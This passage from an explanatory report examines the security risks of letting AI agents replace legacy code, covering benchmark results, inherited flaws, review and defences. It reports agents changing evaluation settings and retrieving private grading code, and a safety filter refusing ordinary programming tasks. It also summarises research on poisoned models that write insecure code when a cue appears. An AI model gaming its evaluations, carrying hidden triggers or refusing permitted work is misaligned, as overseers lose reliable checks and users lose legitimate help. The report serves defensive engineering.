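Even then, companies would give agents the easier tasks unless someone assigned the work at random. That is becoming difficult because a group without AI is hard to recruit. According to the technology publisher O'Reilly, METR found that many developers no longer want to work without it. Randomising the safeguards is more practical. A company could put all its agents' changes through the usual checks, add a shadow run for a randomly chosen half, and count the faults that reach customers from each group.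 Detecting a fall in the failure rate from 3% to 2% would take about 3,800 changes in each group. At the pace of its busy day in October, Microsoft's Copilot Cowork team could collect that many in about a week, though it would still need months to see which ones failed.

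## Security flaws and hidden behaviour that a clean rollout can miss

Feature flags, fallback and regression gates only protect against faults that crash something, slow it down or change an answer often enough for a test, a monitoring job or a customer to notice. A security flaw may have none of these effects until somebody attacks the program.

Suppose an agent ports the shop's order-history page. In the old program, a separate file checked that an order belonged to the customer asking for it, and the port leaves that check out. Customers look up only their own orders, so a differential test on a million past requests finds no differences, and the canary matches the baseline. Then someone changes the order number in the URL by one and reads a stranger's home address. The server logs a successful request, and no exception triggers fallback. Once the shop finds out, it can turn off the flag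 in seconds, but by then customers' addresses have already leaked.

A rollback can also bring back a security flaw that the new version had fixed, as it does for Trigger.dev's customers who stay on the old version of Bun to avoid a regression.

### Scoring the same code twice

Researchers measure this problem by running one set of tests that checks whether each program works and another that attacks it. *BaxBench* (2025) covers 28 web applications, each in 14 programming frameworks, for a total of 392 tasks. The best of 11 models wrote a working program about 60% of the time, but no model wrote one that was both correct and secure more than 35% of the time. Attacks succeeded against about half of the programs that worked.

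*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on existing projects, which is closer to replacing live code. Its SusVibes benchmark has 186 tasks from open-source Python projects, each based on a feature that a developer wrote with a security flaw and somebody later fixed. An agent had to write the feature again from a description that didn't mention the flaw. Claude 4 Sonnet, in the framework that suited it best, wrote working code for 57.0% of the tasks and code that was both working and secure for 11.8%.

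One SusVibes task was a password check in Django. When an account had no usable password, the agent's version replied at once, while the developers' version deliberately took as long as a real check. With the agent's version, an attacker can work out which usernames exist by timing the replies. Logins still succeed and fail correctly, and a canary that compared response times would have shown the change as an improvement.

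Endor Labs, which sells security tools, has run newer models on SusVibes. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote working code for 156 of 179 tasks, and 67 of those answers were also secure. One task came from the compiler for the Vyper language. The flawed version stored an array's new length before copying its contents, so later safety checks used the wrong length and let a program write outside the array. Swapping two lines of the correct version brings the flaw back, and every functional test still passes.

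Models may also remember the published fix. Endor Labs therefore removes answers that seem to come from memory or from looking the fix up (Compagna, 2026, *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*). Removing them moved Fable 5.1 ahead of Claude Opus 5 on security, as Opus 5's score fell from 46.4% to 32.4% and Fable 5.1's fell from 41.3% to 37.4%. A language model decides which answers to remove, so the corrected scores are uncertain too.

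*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) contains 450 tasks based on 150 real flaws in seven languages. Each flaw has three tasks: filling in a function, writing a whole file and rebuilding a larger part of the project. Claude Fable 5 had the highest score for secure working code, 25.1%, but it secured only about 12% of the flaws in all three tasks. In one task, Kimi K3 wrote a file importer and tested it with 33 checks of its own. The importer passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. It failed them because it read uploaded files with a standard routine that also carries out instructions hidden in them. Two other models used the safe version of that routine.

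Agents do much better on small pieces of code. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) used CWEval, a benchmark of 119 tasks that take about ten lines of code each. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote secure, working code for 86.7% of them when the prompt stressed security. A system that also looked up likely weaknesses and tested for them raised this to 92.1%.

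| Benchmark and date | Model | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BaxBench*, 2025 | Best of 11 | About 60% | At most 35% | About half on average |
| SusVibes, 2025 | Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| SusVibes, September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |
| SusVibes, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Last Secure Code Benchmark, October 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 28% |
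| CWEval, October 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 94.2% | 86.7% | 92% |

None of these scores measures how often ordinary AI-written code contains a flaw. Every SusVibes task is a feature that a person first got wrong, so the original developers would score zero, and the benchmark can't show that agents write less secure code than people. Wu and colleagues also favoured flaws with large fixes in large projects. However, the SusVibes tests check for one known flaw per task, so code that passes may contain others.

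Security has improved more slowly than function. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a study funded by the security company Checkmarx. Four models solved 83–95% of 200 tasks, up from 44–61% for an earlier generation, but only 24–36% of the answers were also free of the relevant security flaw. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) put the average share of secure answers across models at 56%, almost the same as before. By October the average was 62%, and the two best models reached 73% (Veracode, 2026). Veracode sells security testing, so it had no commercial reason to report that the problem was shrinking.

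### Flaws copied from the old code

An agent that replaces a program reads much of the old code, which may be insecure. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, tested whether agents copy flaws from the code they read. They chose 20 places in C and C++ projects where a memory flaw had once existed, deleted the code there and had agents rewrite it. Each project came in two versions, one where similar code elsewhere contained the necessary safety check and one where it didn't.

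GPT-5.6 Sol's code withstood the known attack in 91 of 100 runs when the nearby code was safe, and in 42 of 100 when it was unsafe. The average gap for five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, was 35.4 percentage points. The gap would probably be smaller in most projects, because the researchers picked places that had similar code to copy. In a second experiment, where the neighbouring programs were unrelated to the task, the gap was 7.8 points.

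Telling agents to follow the existing code's style made them copy more of that code. For GLM 5.3, it doubled the harm done by insecure neighbouring code, from 4.5 to 9 points. Yet the instruction is normal for a port, and Sumner had Bun's agents copy the old program's structure closely. Warning agents not to copy bugs worked better, but it also made them copy fewer of the good examples.

A differential test passes any flaw that both versions share, and it can also delay a repair. If the agent notices that the old page lacks an ownership check and adds one, the two versions behave differently, and the gate blocks the change until an engineer approves the difference.

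### What AI review and safer languages remove

When Sun and colleagues asked agents to look for bugs in insecure code they had just written, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. A separate review step can therefore remove many of the flaws an agent introduces. In the Endor Labs run, 89 of Fable 5.1's 156 working answers were insecure. A reviewer that caught 70% of those would miss about 27, or 29% of the answers that passed review. This is only a rough guide, because the tasks were different and a reviewer would also reject some safe code.

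Review by a different model may catch more flaws. In tests by Wu and colleagues, the best of six models wrote secure, working code for 113 of the 450 tasks, but at least one of the six did so for 198. They conclude that a second model should review the first one's work. That seems likely to help, although writing secure code is a different skill from spotting another model's mistakes, and no model wrote secure, working code for the other 252 tasks.

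CSIS's *AI-Driven Code Analysis* reports that developers found over 500 vulnerabilities with Anthropic's Claude Code Security, which proposes repairs for a person to approve. That total doesn't include the flaws the tool missed. Vercel's *DeepsecBench* counts misses, using 231 known flaws in application code. The top score was 35.58 out of 100 on a measure that combines the share of flaws found with the share of reports that were correct. Vercel estimates that scanning a full production codebase costs from about $1,200 to more than $5,000, depending on the model, and a team has to repeat the scan as the code changes.

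Human review costs far more than writing the code. Fable 5.1's run cost $672, while Haynes estimates that reading all 156 working answers would cost $7,800, at half an hour each and $100 an hour. All of them would need reading because nobody knows in advance which 67 are safe.

Memory-safe languages prevent one group of flaws without any review. A program in ordinary Rust stops if it tries to write outside an array, so an attacker can cause an outage but can't corrupt memory. But every SusVibes project is in Python, which is memory-safe, and most of the working code still had the flaw. Vyper's compiler is also a Python program, and its flaw was in the code it generated.

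Memory flaws are also the kind that agents already avoid most often. Across the six models that Wu and colleagues tested, 34.3% of attempts at memory-safety tasks produced code that worked and was secure, compared with 18.3% for access control and 0.7% for tasks where the program could reveal private information. An agent can tell from the code that an array needs a length check, but not who is allowed to read a user's address.

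### Behaviour that waits for a rare condition

Some faults have no effect until a particular condition occurs. They are usually accidental, as when a blank policy crashed Google's quota check or long filenames stopped Bun. They can also be deliberate, if someone has tampered with the code, a library it uses or the model that wrote it.

Researchers have studied that last possibility by planting examples in the training data of language models. Even if the examples are a small share of the data, they can be enough to make a model behave normally until a certain cue appears and then do something harmful, such as write insecure code. Later safety training does not reliably remove the behaviour. A model with a good record on other projects could therefore still write a flaw into this one. None of the companies discussed in earlier sections reported this kind of sabotage in their replacements,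 so for now it is a possibility shown in experiments.

A clean 1% trial is weak evidence against such behaviour. It limits the failure rate only for requests like those in the trial, and an attacker doesn't pick requests at random. Suppose the code misbehaves for a single value of a 64-bit number. An attacker who knows the value can trigger the behaviour with one request. If values arrive at random, a service with 10 million requests a day would take about 5 billion years on average to hit that value, and a canary receiving 1% of those requests would take about 500 billion.

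Reading the code is more useful here than collecting more traffic. Engineers can list every branch that neither the tests nor the shadow run entered and find out what each one is for. This takes minutes for a rule as short as Google's scheduling function, but it is a lot of work for a ported program of 800,000 lines. It won't find the missing ownership check on the order page, because there is no branch to list.

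### Who controls the checks

The agent, team or supplier that produces the artifact should not control the gate, the flags or the metrics. A pass is evidence only if the producer could not have changed the result. OpenAI says that in July 2026 five of its agents ran commands on its research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

Separation also protects against honest mistakes. If the new shipping function counts its own errors, a broken counter can let it pass the canary. The shop should instead count failed requests at the load balancer and compare refunds using the payment company's records. The agent's account should be able to open a pull request but not to change a threshold, edit the gate's copy of the tests or raise a flag from 1% to 5%. An attacker who takes over that account then can't approve their own code.

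Human approval is the weak point, because nobody can carefully judge as many changes as Copilot Cowork's engineers merged on one busy day. The shop could approve low-risk changes automatically and require a second reviewer for any change that affects logins, payments, personal data or the safeguards.

### Precautions and their limits

*Threat modelling* means working out who might attack the program, what they want and which rules would stop them. Wu and colleagues found that adding one sentence asking for secure code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 24.7% to 46.2%, but hardly helped with flaws that expose private information. That sentence doesn't specify what is private. If the shop writes "customers may see only their own orders" in the specification, the agent has a rule to follow and an engineer can test it.

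*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) supports giving agents specific requirements. Programs written with requirements supplied from a database were about as secure as those written with prompts tailored to BaxBench's attacks. However, each run covered only 28 applications, and in one run the security tests failed to finish on 10 of them.

Leaving the agent to do the threat modelling is less effective. When Claude 4 Sonnet had to choose the likely weaknesses in a SusVibes task before starting, its score for secure working code rose from 11.8% to 14.5%, but its score for working code fell from 57.0% to 50.0%. A defence can break a feature, as in Al Mamun and Uddin's example of a function that correctly blocked an attack on web-page headers but also rejected browsers that listed more than one language. The regression gate should therefore run again after every security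 repair.

In an independent security review, a person or a separate team tries to break into the finished program. The reviewers should work from the threat model and not rely on the agent's explanation of its code. They can find combinations of small faults that no single test covers, but only in the parts they have time to examine, and later changes to the code may invalidate their findings.

Fuzzing can try far more inputs than a reviewer can. But showing one customer another's address doesn't crash anything, so the shop has to give the fuzzer a rule to check. For example, a test can log in as customer A, request thousands of random order numbers and fail if any reply contains customer B's address. Such tests catch only violations of rules that someone has written down.

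For a small piece of code, a *formal equivalence proof* can show that the old and new versions agree on every possible input. Suppose the old function divides a weight in grams by 1,000 and rounds up, while the new one adds 999, divides by 1,000 and drops the remainder. Write the weight as 1000q + r, where r is between 0 and 999:

- If r is 0, the old function gives q. The new one divides 1000q + 999 by 1,000 and also gives q.
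- If r is at least 1, the old function gives q + 1. The new one divides a number between 1000(q + 1) and 1000(q + 1) + 998, and also gives q + 1.

Software called a solver can check automatically whether the two versions are equivalent by searching for an input on which they differ. If it proves that no such input exists, they are equivalent. This check soon becomes impractical for code with complicated loops, a database or several tasks running at once.

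The proof also has to describe the machine correctly. The one above assumes that numbers have no maximum size. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 999 to a weight above 2,147,482,648 grams (about 2,147 tonnes) can produce a negative number. An attacker can enter such a weight in an order, even though no real parcel is that heavy. If the old function has a security flaw, a correct equivalence proof shows that the new one has it too.

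*Least privilege* limits the damage from flaws that nobody finds. The shipping function needs a parcel's weight, size and destination, so it can run under an account that can read only the rate table. Even if attackers take over the function, they can't use that account to read card numbers. The order-history page is harder to restrict because it has to read addresses. The database could release only the logged-in customer's orders, which would have stopped the leak despite the missing check, provided someone had set up the database rule correctly.

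A *signed record of origin* states which source code, build system and model produced an artifact, and who approved it. The build system signs the record with a key that the agent can't use, and the servers refuse any file whose record doesn't match. This prevents someone from swapping the file after review. If a model later turns out to be compromised, the company can also use the records to find everything that model wrote. The signature doesn't make the code safe, because a flaw that passes review will still have a valid record.

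### Someone has to repair it

A rollback gives the team time to find and fix a fault. If the legacy path is gone or contains the same security hole, a rollback doesn't help, and engineers have to repair the new code while attackers may be exploiting it. They need to know what the code is for as well as what it does. An engineer who doesn't know why island parcels round up could mistake the rule for a bug and remove it while fixing something else.

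Agents can make many of these repairs, but a company with no other way to fix its software depends on the agent being available and not refusing the task. Wu and colleagues report that Anthropic's safety filter rejected some of Fable 5's attempts, although the tasks were ordinary programming and never mentioned security. Such a filter may be more likely to reject an urgent repair to a security hole. Someone also has to judge whether the agent's repair is right, which is difficult for a person who has never read the program.

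The shop can run a drill to find out how long its engineers take to repair the service without an agent. Someone plants a fault in a copy of the service, and the engineer on duty finds and repairs it with an agent. The engineer also repairs a different fault without one. If the repair without an agent takes two days, the shop needs a legacy path that can run for at least two days, or a way to switch the feature off for that long. The engineers should also write down the reason for each odd rule during the port, while the old code and the people who know it are still there. Managers have to set aside hours for reading the code, because in most weeks this will feel like wasted time when an agent could change the code in minutes.
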